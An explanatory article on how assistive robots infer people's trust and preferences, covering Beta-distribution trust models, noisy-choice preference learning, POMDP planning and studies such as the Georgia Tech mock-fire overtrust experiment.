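# How robots estimate people's trust and learn their preferences when assisting decisions

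## Trust, preferences and robot assistance: the basic ideas

Assistive robots fetch and carry objects, help people steer machines, and advise them on what to do next. To do any of this well for a particular person, a robot needs to estimate how much the person trusts it and what the person wants. Roboticists call these *hidden variables* because the robot's cameras and force sensors cannot measure them directly. The robot has to infer them from what the person says, chooses or does.

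Suppose a robot arm is clearing a dinner table, and its owner presses the stop button as it reaches for a wine glass. She may doubt that the gripper can hold a thin stem, or she may trust the gripper but prefer to carry that glass herself. The robot registers the same button press in both cases, but it should respond differently. If she doubts the gripper, and the gripper is in fact good, the robot could win her trust by moving something unbreakable first. If she prefers to carry the glass, a run of successes should not change her choice, and the robot should leave the glass alone. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of unwarranted doubt, in which inexperienced participants stopped a robot from moving a wine glass that it was fully able to handle.

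### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Roboticists have largely adopted this definition. By this definition, letting a robot carry an empty plastic bottle takes hardly any trust, because the person loses nothing if the robot drops it.

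Lee and See separate trust, which is an attitude, from *reliance*, which is behaviour, such as letting the arm carry on or taking its advice. They do so because some earlier authors had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the vulnerable act itself. Under those definitions, anything that changes behaviour looks like a change in trust, including being busy or feeling confident in one's own manual skill. An operator can trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it is not worth the effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that trust is a broad impression of a system, whereas people decide whether to rely on it case by case.

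Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to the robot. Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, treat it as a property of the machine, so two people can face the same arm, with the same record of drops, and trust it differently. (They also describe a stricter philosophical usage, on which people can trust only someone who is free to let them down, and merely rely on everything else. Engineers mostly ignore it.)

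Liking a robot is also different from trusting it, though it can affect trust ratings. Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, tracked people's eyes while a human hand, a humanoid robot hand or a simple gripper pointed. People used the pointing from the human and humanoid hands but not from the gripper, although all three were equally reliable. Their trust ratings did not match that difference. The best predictors of the ratings were how intelligent and how likeable the hand seemed.

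### Calibration

*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the robot can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the robot's capability, and undertrust (which Lee and See call distrust) is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours. Undertrust tends to lead to disuse. For example, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. The wine-glass owner's decision to stop a capable gripper out of doubt is a smaller example of disuse.

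Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone has poor resolution if they trust an arm that drops one glass in ten about as much as one that drops one in a thousand. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right part of the machine or the right moment. For example, an owner might trust an arm with bottles but not with stemmed glasses because it is good only with bottles. Chen and colleagues represent trust as a single number, which is convenient but can't describe an owner who trusts the arm only with bottles.

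If the aim is calibration, a trust score can be too high. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, propose treating "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust, and a moderate to high answer as healthy. That seems reasonable only as a warning, since complete trust in a robot arm that never drops anything is well calibrated. As *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) states explicitly, a score can show miscalibration only when compared with independent evidence of how the system performs. Users need that evidence too. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people came to follow an accurate chatbot more than an inaccurate one (67 versus 21 per cent of the time) only if they learned the right answer after each conversation.

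Muir argued in 1987, as Beltrão and colleagues summarise it, that designers should make a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive, help users decide which functions to hand over, and correct trust that had drifted. Lee and Moray (1992) then studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could run it by hand or use automatic controllers. They modelled trust at each moment as a function of trust a moment earlier, how the task was going, and whether the automation had just failed. Most models of *trust dynamics*, meaning how trust changes from one interaction to the next, descend from this one.

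Lee and Moray also listed what trust can rest on: performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). The robot models keep mainly the performance part. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) gives some support for this, as it found that operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. But a model that tracks only successes and failures does not cover the case of a competent robot whose goals differ from the user's.

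### Measuring trust

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty ways of measuring trust. Some record heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity, but the robot studies mostly use questionnaires, quick repeated ratings and behaviour.

Muir's questionnaire, in the version that Chen and colleagues used, has four questions. How well can you predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment? How much can you count on it to do its job? How much faith do you have that it will cope with similar situations in future? How much do you trust it overall? People answer each on a scale from 1 to 7, and their trust score is the average.

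Questionnaires ask people directly about their trust, but they either interrupt the task or come after it and depend on memory. Kohn and colleagues report that the most cited one, a twelve-item checklist from 2000, is biased towards positive answers. Two questionnaires with "trust" in the title may also measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) used one scale that asks what percentage of the time the robot was reliable and another that asks whether its movements made the person uneasy. A robot arm could score well on the first and badly on the second.

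A trust score taken once, at the end, also misses how trust changed. Two people can finish with the same score when one has been gaining trust and the other losing it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view. Researchers can instead ask for a single quick rating, often on a slider, after every trial. Guo and Yang used data from people who had rated their trust after each of 100 trials with a team of drones. These ratings show trust rising and falling, but one item measures trust less fully than twelve, and people who are busy or short of time cannot keep stopping to report.

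Without asking any questions, a robot can log at every step whether the person intervenes, follows its advice, double-checks it, or hesitates. But trust is only one cause of this behaviour. An owner who lets the arm take the glass may do so because they are on the phone. Kohn and colleagues list other causes: people let automation run when they are overloaded, take over when the stakes are high, and tend to rely on a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

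The link between people's trust in an aid and their use of it varies greatly in strength. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a study of an automated aid for choosing safe manoeuvres, found correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 between people's trust ratings and their compliance with the aid, so ratings accounted for roughly 35 to 45 per cent of the variation in compliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found a figure of 5.8 per cent among dermatologists taking advice from an AI system. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave one group an aid that improved from 50 to 100 per cent reliable and another group an aid that declined from 100 to 50. People's use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings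 did not differ. A robot that infers trust from behaviour therefore has real but noisy evidence, and the amount of noise depends on the task.

### Preferences as weights

To compute with preferences, roboticists write them as a *reward function*, which scores each outcome or motion by how well it matches what the person wants. The score is usually a weighted sum of features, such as a motion's speed and steadiness. The *preference weights* represent how much each feature matters to that person. Inferring the reward function from someone's choices or actions is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

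People do not choose perfectly, so the robot also needs a model of how choices relate to scores. The usual one is the *noisy-choice model* (papers call it Boltzmann rationality): people pick better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it for any set of options. With two options, A and B, it reads:

P(choose A) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

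Here r is the score, exp(x) means about 2.718 raised to the power x, and β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0, the person picks at random. When β is large, the person picks the better option almost every time.

Suppose the arm can carry the glass fast or slowly. The fast motion has speed 1 and steadiness 0, and the slow one has speed 0 and steadiness 1. The robot considers just two possible owners and sets β to 1.

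| Possible owner | Weight on speed | Weight on steadiness | Score, fast | Score, slow | Chance of picking slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Hurried | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |

Before it has any evidence from this owner, the robot gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, called the *prior*. The owner then picks the slow motion. Using *Bayes' rule*, the robot multiplies each prior probability by the chance of a slow choice if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. "Careful" gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, and "hurried" gives 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135. Dividing 0.44 by the total of 0.575 gives 0.77. The robot's *belief*, its probability distribution over the hidden thing, has moved from 50 to 77 per cent "careful". A second slow choice would take it to 91 per cent.

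The coefficient β affects how far a single mistake can mislead the robot. If a careful owner presses "fast" by mistake on the first question, a robot with β at 1 lowers its belief in "careful" from 50 to 14 per cent, and a few more answers will repair it. With β at 3, the belief drops to about 0.3 per cent, because the robot assumes that people hardly ever slip. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also found, on a larger scale, that overestimating β is especially harmful. β can't be estimated from choices alone, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires some cases where the reward is already known.

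Another complaint concerns the model's origin in econometrics, where people choose among a few separate options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue that it fits robot motions poorly, because motions vary continuously and many are nearly identical. The model remains the standard. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training AI models on people's comparisons of their outputs, starts from it and proposes letting β vary with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be.

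Jeon and colleagues' main contribution was to show that the same formula fits many kinds of behaviour. A push on the robot's arm is a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. Pressing the stop button is a choice to stop the robot rather than leave it alone, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do has a low score.

If the owner stopped the arm because she prefers to carry the wine glass herself, the robot's inference is right. If she would gladly have the glass carried and doubts only the gripper, the inference is wrong, and the robot will learn to avoid a job she wants done. The formula has no term for trust, so it effectively takes her trust as known and treats the stop as evidence about her preferences alone. Chen and colleagues do the opposite: they fix the reward, tell participants what it is, and treat a stop as evidence about trust alone.

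### Planning when something is hidden

An estimate is useful only if it changes what the robot does. The standard tool for choosing actions over several steps is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (for example, what is still on the table), a set of actions (such as reaching for the glass or a bottle), probabilities for which state follows each action, and a reward for each step. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, or rule for picking an action in every state, that gives the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count somewhat less than immediate ones.

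An MDP assumes that the robot can observe the whole state. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the robot plans from its belief about the state. For example, it might believe that the owner's trust is low with probability 0.3, medium with probability 0.5 and high with probability 0.2, and update those numbers by Bayes' rule each time she intervenes or chooses not to. The policy then maps beliefs to actions.

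An action that earns little reward now can therefore still be worthwhile if it reveals or changes the hidden part so that later actions earn more. For instance, Chen and colleagues' robot moves plastic bottles before it tries the glass.

A person's next move could in principle depend on everything that has happened so far, but a planner cannot handle a history that keeps growing. Chen and colleagues therefore use trust as a compact summary of that history. Trust is harder to plan with than preferences, the other hidden quantity. Models usually treat preference weights as fixed, so the robot only has to learn them. But trust may change with every success or failure, so the robot also has to predict how its own actions will affect it.

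### Who decides, and who moves

People play three roles in the cases that follow. A person may supervise a robot as it acts, stepping in or correcting it when necessary. A person may receive the robot's advice and decide what to do with it. Or the person and the robot may control the motion at the same time, which is called *shared autonomy*. These roles can overlap. Someone who pushes a moving robot arm briefly shares control of it, but pushes count as supervision here because the robot otherwise moves the arm itself.

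| Case | Role | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Drones on surveillance | Decides on advice | Weighs the drones' danger alerts while also steering |
| Guide robot in a simulated fire | Decides on advice | Follows the robot or finds another way out |
| Clearing a table | Supervises | Lets the robot take an object or steps in |
| Questions about motions | Supervises | Picks the better of the motions on offer |
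| Pushes and plain language | Supervises | Corrects the robot by hand or in words |
| Shared control of an arm | Both control | Steers while the robot assists |
| Reconnaissance | Decides on advice | Accepts or rejects a recommendation |
| Robots that mislead | Both control | Acts on the same task as the robot |

How much a robot can infer about trust from a person's behavior depends on the person's role. Reviewing earlier work, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, report that overload can lower people's trust in a robot they are supervising. People doing a task with a robot's help tend to rely on it more when overloaded, whether or not they believe its suggestions. So when a busy person takes a robot's advice, that is weak evidence of trust. The evidence is much stronger when a supervisor with nothing else to do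 watches the robot's arm close on a glass and doesn't intervene.

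## Estimating trust from a drone's successes and failures

Guo and Yang's model estimates a user's trust from the drones' record of successes and failures, and uses occasional ratings from the user to correct the estimate. They leave out the user's behaviour because a busy person's behaviour is weak evidence of trust.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' photographs. Each task had its own display, and participants could see only one at a time. An automatic detector helped them find threats. It was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and it could miss a threat or raise a false alarm. After each of 100 trials, participants rated their trust in the drones, which is scaled from 0 to 1 in the model.

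### The Beta model

Guo and Yang represent a person's trust after each trial as a *Beta distribution*, a curve that spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape (papers usually write them as α and β). Roughly, a is the person's accumulated good experience with the robot and b is the bad. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

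predicted trust = a / (a + b)

After a success, a goes up by a fixed amount called the success gain. After a failure, b goes up by the failure gain. Four numbers describe each person: the starting values of a and b, and the two gains.

Guo and Yang illustrate the model with gains of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Suppose someone with those gains starts at a = 100 and b = 50, so trust is 100/150, or 0.67. If the detector is right on the next trial, a becomes 120 and trust rises to 120/170, or 0.71. If the detector is wrong, b becomes 100 and trust falls to 100/200, or 0.50.

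The fall is about four times the rise, although the failure gain is only two and a half times the success gain. This is because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. Even if both gains were 20, a failure would lower this person's trust about twice as much as a success would raise it. When trust is below about 0.3, it has much more room to rise, so a success changes it more than a failure does, even with a success gain of 20 and a failure gain of 50.

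The sizes of a and b represent how settled the person's trust is. Someone who starts at a = 10 and b = 5 also has trust of 0.67, but a single failure would lower it to 0.15. Each new event counts for less as experience accumulates. After 100 trials with a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time, the person in the example has a = 1,900 and b = 550, and another failure lowers trust by less than 0.02. The model thus reproduces three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it settles down with experience.

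### Where trust settles

The level at which it settles follows from the update rule. Call the detector's reliability r. After n trials, it has succeeded about r × n times and failed about (1 − r) × n times, so a has grown by r × n × (success gain) and b by (1 − r) × n × (failure gain). When n is large, the starting values hardly matter and n cancels out:

long-run trust = r × (success gain) / [r × (success gain) + (1 − r) × (failure gain)]

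With gains of 20 and 50 and a reliability of 90 per cent, this is 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78. At 80 per cent it is 0.62, and at 70 per cent it is 0.48.

All of these are well below the detector's reliability, but whether that is undertrust depends on what the rating means. If 0.78 means "I expect it to be right 78 per cent of the time", the person is underestimating a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time, and more experience will never correct the mistake. Someone estimating reliability by Bayes' rule would give successes and failures equal gains, which would reduce the formula to r.

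But Lee and See define trust in terms of whether the machine will help a person achieve a goal, and some failures do more harm than a success does good. Suppose each failure does 2.5 times as much harm as each success does good, the same ratio as the gains. If a success is worth 1 point, ten trials at 70 per cent reliability produce 7 points of benefit and 7.5 of harm. The user would be slightly better off without the detector, so trust of 0.48 seems fair. At 90 per cent, the detector produces 9 points of benefit and 2.5 of harm, and long-run trust is well above 0.5. In general, if someone's gains have the same ratio as the real harm of a failure and benefit of a success, their long-run trust falls below 0.5 exactly when the machine does more harm than good.

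If a failure does no more harm than a success does good, the same 0.48 is undertrust, and the user may switch off a detector that helps. The model can't distinguish these cases because it fits the gains to people's ratings and doesn't include the harm or good that results. It also uses one gain for all failures, although missing a threat and raising a false alarm rarely do equal harm. To judge whether someone's trust is too low, a robot would also need to estimate how that person weighs the outcomes. A later system for reconnaissance missions tries to learn this alongside trust.

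### Fitting the model to a new user

To find the four numbers for someone new, Guo and Yang start with the people who used the drones before. For each of them, they find the four numbers that make that person's 100 ratings most probable. The distribution of these numbers across people becomes the prior for the new user. (They treat the four numbers as independent of one another, because the dataset is too small to show how they vary together.)

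The new user rates their trust after each of ten training trials, and then once every ten trials. After each rating, the system searches again for the four numbers that best fit both this user's ratings so far and what was common among earlier users. Between ratings, the gains stay fixed, and only the drones' successes and failures change the trust estimate.

Guo and Yang tested their model by treating each of the 39 participants in turn as the new user and the other 38 as the earlier ones. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. On the same data, the error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model (1992) and 0.139 for OPTIMo (2015). Guo and Yang suggest that the older models did worse because they use a linear rule, under which a failure lowers trust as much on the hundredth trial as on the first, and because they can predict values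 below 0 or above 1.

This win is more limited than it looks because OPTIMo normally uses people's interventions as well, and Guo and Yang removed that input so that all three models had only the drones' performance to work with. The error also depends on how often the user gives a rating, rising to 0.085 with a rating every 25 trials and falling to 0.059 with one every two trials. Extending the training from 10 trials to 40 made less difference, lowering the error to 0.068.

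Guo and Yang also did not compare their model with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that trust has not changed since the last rating. Most participants' trust changed little after the early trials, so this assumption might have predicted their trust quite well.

### Three types of user

Participants differed widely, which the average error does not show. Guo and Yang grouped them by how badly the model predicted their trust ratings and by how high those ratings were, and found three types. The trust of *Bayesian decision makers* followed the drones' record and then settled, as the model predicts. The trust of *oscillators* swung up and down throughout. *Disbelievers* reported low trust from beginning to end, and four participants gave ratings close to zero almost every time.

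Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people using a less accurate detector, right 62 to 70 per cent of the time.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Model's error | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Average success gain | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
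| Average failure gain | 1.88 | 6.48 | 0.07 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% of trials | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs themselves | 51% of trials | 78% | 54% |
| Steering score, out of 1,000 | 695 | 562 | 712 |

Among the Bayesian decision makers, the average failure gain was slightly smaller than the average success gain, so the lopsided gains of 20 and 50 were not typical of this group. With a detector that is right 66 per cent of the time, the average gains imply long-run trust of about 0.70, which is not undertrust. This is only a rough estimate, and the group's actual ratings were lower, with a geometric mean of about 0.57. The scoring may partly explain the gains, because a wrong answer about a threat earned no points but carried no further penalty, which gave participants little reason to weigh failures more heavily than successes.

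Despite their caution, the disbelievers scored about the same as the others at detecting threats. They did worse at the steering task, which they could not see while checking photographs, and finished about 120 points behind the Bayesian decision makers, out of a possible 1,500.

The "oscillator" group consists of the people whose ratings the model predicts badly, so the label partly describes the model's failure. Their fitted gains are close to zero, which means the model treats their ratings as noise around a nearly constant level. The swings may well have a cause that the model leaves out, such as whether the latest error was a missed threat or a false alarm.

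Knowing a person's type before they start would be useful. Chung and Yang tried to predict it from seven characteristics, including neuroticism and expectations of automation, and their predictions were right 70 per cent of the time. But 70 per cent of the participants were Bayesian decision makers, so predicting that type for everyone would have been about as accurate.

### Adding evidence from the person

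OPTIMo came last in Guo and Yang's comparison, but it was tested without its distinctive input. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) explains that OPTIMo is meant for a supervisor who can take control at any moment. In Xu's study, a simulated drone followed a coastline, a road or a forest path on its own, and the supervisor could steer it back when it strayed.

OPTIMo updates its estimate of the supervisor's trust every few seconds. It first shifts the estimate up or down according to how well the drone is doing and whether its performance has just improved or worsened. Then it uses Bayes' rule to revise the estimate based on what the supervisor does. If the supervisor takes the controls, for example, it becomes more probable that trust is low or has just dropped. Supervisors could also press buttons to report that they had gained or lost trust, and they gave a full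 rating after each one-minute session.

Supervisors sometimes intervene for reasons other than distrust. If a supervisor has just chosen a new path for the drone to follow, they have to steer anyway, so OPTIMo treats taking the controls as weaker evidence of distrust. The model also assumes that some button presses are mistakes, because several participants told Xu that they had pressed the wrong button in haste.

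In Xu's data from 21 people, trust ratings were strongly related to how much the person had intervened during the session but only weakly related to the drone's failures. This counts against models that rely on performance alone, although the drone's count of its own failures was crude. It included only the moments when the software produced no steering command, so steering along the wrong edge did not count as a failure. Xu reports that OPTIMo, using all its inputs, predicted people's ratings better than several earlier models did. It needs some training data from each user and a task in which people can intervene.

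Sensors on the body could provide evidence even when the person does nothing. Alzahrani (2025), in *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, had 43 people wear a wristband and eye-tracking glasses while they played a bluffing card game against a small humanoid robot. Whenever the robot declared its cards, the player either accepted the claim or challenged it. The best program used heart rate, skin temperature, skin conductance, pulse and blinking to predict the player's choice. It was right 68.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because the program predicted a decision, this is evidence about reliance rather than trust.

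The measurements also look odd. Players' skin temperature averaged 28.3°C when they accepted the robot's claim and 25.2°C when they challenged it. The standard deviation for challenges was 8.75°C, which is implausibly large for people sitting indoors. Heart rate was also about 11 per cent lower when players challenged the claim, and its spread was much wider. Both patterns are roughly what we would expect if about one in nine of the "distrust" entries were zeros, perhaps because some players never challenged the robot in a particular session. If so, the program may partly have been detecting missing data.

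Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, looked at body movement instead. Fourteen people wore motion-tracking sensors and held a beaker while a robot arm poured in a supposedly hazardous chemical, which was really coarse salt. After each pour, they chose which they trusted more, the arm's latest motion or their favourite so far. The researchers correctly predicted 84 per cent of these choices from the arm's motion and from signs such as how quickly the person reacted and where their head was pointing.

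This method predicts which of two motions a person will choose, not how much they trust the robot. The choice could reflect a preference for faster motions as much as any difference in trust. The dataset was also small, with only 210 real comparisons. The researchers generated another 630 artificial comparisons from these, apparently before setting aside the test data, which would make the test easier than it should be.

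Unlike Guo and Yang, they did not report testing the model on people whose data it had never seen. Such a test matters because the same sign can mean opposite things in different people. One participant tended to prefer the new motion when paying more attention to the task, while another tended to prefer it when paying less.

The Beta model is also limited because it updates its trust estimate only after a task ends. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) update a and b at each of 20 steps as a robot arm carries a tile past an obstacle. They score each step with a reward function learned from a person's demonstrations of the task. Steps that score above a threshold add to a, and the others add to b. During one successful run, estimated trust fell from 16 per cent to below 10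 per cent, then rose to 21 per cent.

The test of the method had one participant, a man who rated his trust at the end of each of five runs. The step-by-step estimate was further from his rating than the end-of-task model's estimate in the first two runs and closer in the last three. In the final run, it missed by 0.2 percentage points, while the end-of-task model missed by 18. Because he gave no ratings during the runs, there is no way to tell whether his trust really dipped in the middle.

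### Is one number enough?

A single trust number can be misleading even for a machine with one job. Chung and Yang's least reliable detector was right in 62 out of 100 trials. Its "clear" reports were right 54 times out of 56, but its "danger" reports were right only 8 times out of 44. A sensible user would accept nearly every "clear" and check every "danger", and a single level of trust can't describe that policy.

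The problem is bigger for a household robot that does many different jobs. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied 32 people in two settings. In one, a robot picked up objects and moved around a mock apartment. In the other, a simulated self-driving car parked and drove through traffic. Participants rated how much they trusted the robot to do three tasks. Then they watched it succeed or fail at two others, and rated their trust for the first three again.

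Trust carried over mostly to similar tasks. After people had watched the household robot, their trust in the task they had seen differed from their trust in another task of the same kind by only 0.28 points on a 7-point scale. For a task of a different kind, such as moving around the room after they had watched it pick things up, the difference was 1.78 points. What people saw did change their trust in the other kind of task, but by less. Difficulty mattered too: after a success, trust carried over more readily to tasks that people considered easier. (Participants had sorted the tasks into groups before rating them, which may have encouraged them to think in categories.)

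Soh and colleagues therefore model trust as a function of the task. They use the words in each task's description to place tasks in a space where similar ones lie close together. When a person sees the robot succeed at picking up a plastic cup, predicted trust rises most for nearby tasks, such as picking up a glass cup, and less for distant tasks, such as following someone across the room. These models predicted trust better than models that represent trust as a single number when the task or the person was new. A single number is reasonable when tasks hardly vary, as in Guo and Yang's experiment, but it is riskier for a robot that handles both plastic bottles and wine glasses.

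Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people online whether they would hand control to a simulated drone. People's overall trust was strongly correlated with their estimates of both the drone's abilities and its intentions. Xu asked participants to set the drone's intentions aside, which makes their ratings easier to model but less like trust outside the laboratory.

Trust can also change without direct experience, because people tell each other about robots. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) describes an experiment in which 15 pairs of people searched for threats with two drones, one that was right 90 per cent of the time and one that was right 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone and told their partner how much they trusted it. The partner then updated their own rating of that drone.

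The model extends the Beta rule to cover these reports. If a partner's rating is higher than the listener's own, the model adds to a, and if it is lower, the model adds to b. The amount added is a gain specific to the listener, multiplied by the gap between the two ratings and by the listener's trust in the partner. Suppose someone's trust in a drone is 0.5, with a and b both at 50, and a partner they trust at 0.9 rates the drone 0.8. If the gain is 100, a increases by 100 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 27, and trust in the drone rises to 77/127, or 0.61.

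Including the partners' reports reduced the error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. These errors measure how well the model fits ratings it had already used, not how well it predicts new ones. The version with reports has two extra parameters, so it was bound to fit at least as well. The version without them also could not explain changes in someone's trust in a drone that only their partner had used. Still, the ratings did change in those sessions, and a robot that estimates trust only from its own record with each user will overestimate the trust of someone who has just heard about its failures from a colleague.

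## When people followed a faulty robot in a simulated fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, report that all 26 participants in a mock fire at Georgia Tech followed a guide robot during the alarm, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. The Beta model predicts that people will trust a robot less after watching it fail, but here the earlier failures made no visible difference to whether people relied on it.

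Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers, most of them students, each followed a brightly coloured robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, where they read an article and filled in a survey. Nobody had told them to expect an emergency. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took 13 volunteers straight to the conference room but went into the wrong room first and drove around in circles with the other 13.

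The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, marked with exit signs. People tend to leave a burning building by the door they entered, as Wagner notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, so it is striking that everyone went the other way. ("Everyone" means everyone who left the room. According to Ubergizmo (2016), 30 people started the experiment, but two never came out and the researchers excluded two others for unrelated reasons.)

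The researchers then tried worse robots on 16 more people. Five met a robot that had broken down earlier, five met one that could not move, and six met one that pointed them to a dark room blocked by furniture. Research & Development World gives Robinette's count for all 42 people: 37 followed the robot, two waited, and three left by the marked exit. So even among these 16, 11 followed. (A later account by the same group implies that only two people ignored the robot, not three.)

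Following the robot to the back exit was less clearly overtrust than the paper's title suggests, because the back exit was real and the hallway participants had come in by was full of smoke. The dark room is a much better example of overtrust, because participants could see that it had no obvious way out. Most of the six people sent there did not leave the way they had come in, though six is a very small group.

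### Why the robot's record was a poor guide

A robot using the Beta model would predict that the people it had led astray would follow it less readily than the others, but both groups followed it equally. A robot that inferred trust from behaviour would conclude that both groups trusted it highly.

The participants' own reports can't show which estimate is better. Wagner and colleagues (2018) report in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 81 per cent of participants indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they suspect that people inferred this afterwards from what they had done. If so, the questionnaire mostly measured whether people had relied on the robot, which their behaviour already showed.

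The experiment also could not detect a moderate effect. With 13 out of 13 people following the robot, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75 to 100 per cent, so its mistakes might have deterred some people in a larger sample. Trust may also have fallen sharply in the group that saw the mistakes, but not enough for anyone to prefer finding their own way out.

That last possibility is realistic, because something similar happened in a virtual maze. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner asked people to choose before each round whether to use a guide robot. In one version, players could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. According to Wagner and colleagues, people who had a bad guide in the first round tended to report less trust but kept following it in the second. They explained in their comments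 that they thought a bad guide was better than none.

In another version of the same maze, players had 30 seconds to escape or their character would die. After a single failure, the number who chose to follow the robot fell by 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the bonus version. The 50 per cent fall closely matched people's trust ratings. Predicting whether someone will rely on a robot therefore requires knowing both how much they trust it and what they think will happen if they ignore it.

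### Why did they follow it?

Most participants in the mock fire said they had noticed the robot's early mistakes, so unawareness doesn't explain why they followed it. Several other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is the robot's apparent official role. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and the researchers suggest participants may have treated it as an authority figure. This is plausible, but every participant saw the same label, so the experiment can't show what effect it had. Wagner and colleagues describe a study by another group in which a robot asked to be let into a locked dormitory. Groups of people let it in about 70 per cent of the time when it had no disguise, and individuals let it in about 80 per cent of the time when it posed as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. People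 will apparently go along with a robot that has no emergency role, though opening a door takes less trust than choosing an escape route.

Stress and time pressure could also explain the result. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in emergencies are tense, confused and pliable, and react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. Few participants noticed the exit sign, and many focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues define trust as requiring a choice between a risky action, whose outcome depends on the robot, and a safe one, whose outcome does not. It is therefore doubtful that any participants who did not realise they had another option were trusting the robot when they followed it.

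But some participants may have followed the robot because they felt safe. The emergency got low scores for realism, and several participants dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds two other possible reasons from the original paper, that participants were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and Wagner, defines overtrust as underestimating the possible harm, the chance that the robot's recommendation is wrong, or both. Someone who correctly guessed that the fire was fake was not underestimating the harm.

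Feeling safe and being too stressed to think are nearly opposite explanations, but each could be true of different people. Wagner and colleagues point out that participants followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. This does not rule out either explanation, because everyone followed the robot and so no difference between participants could predict who would.

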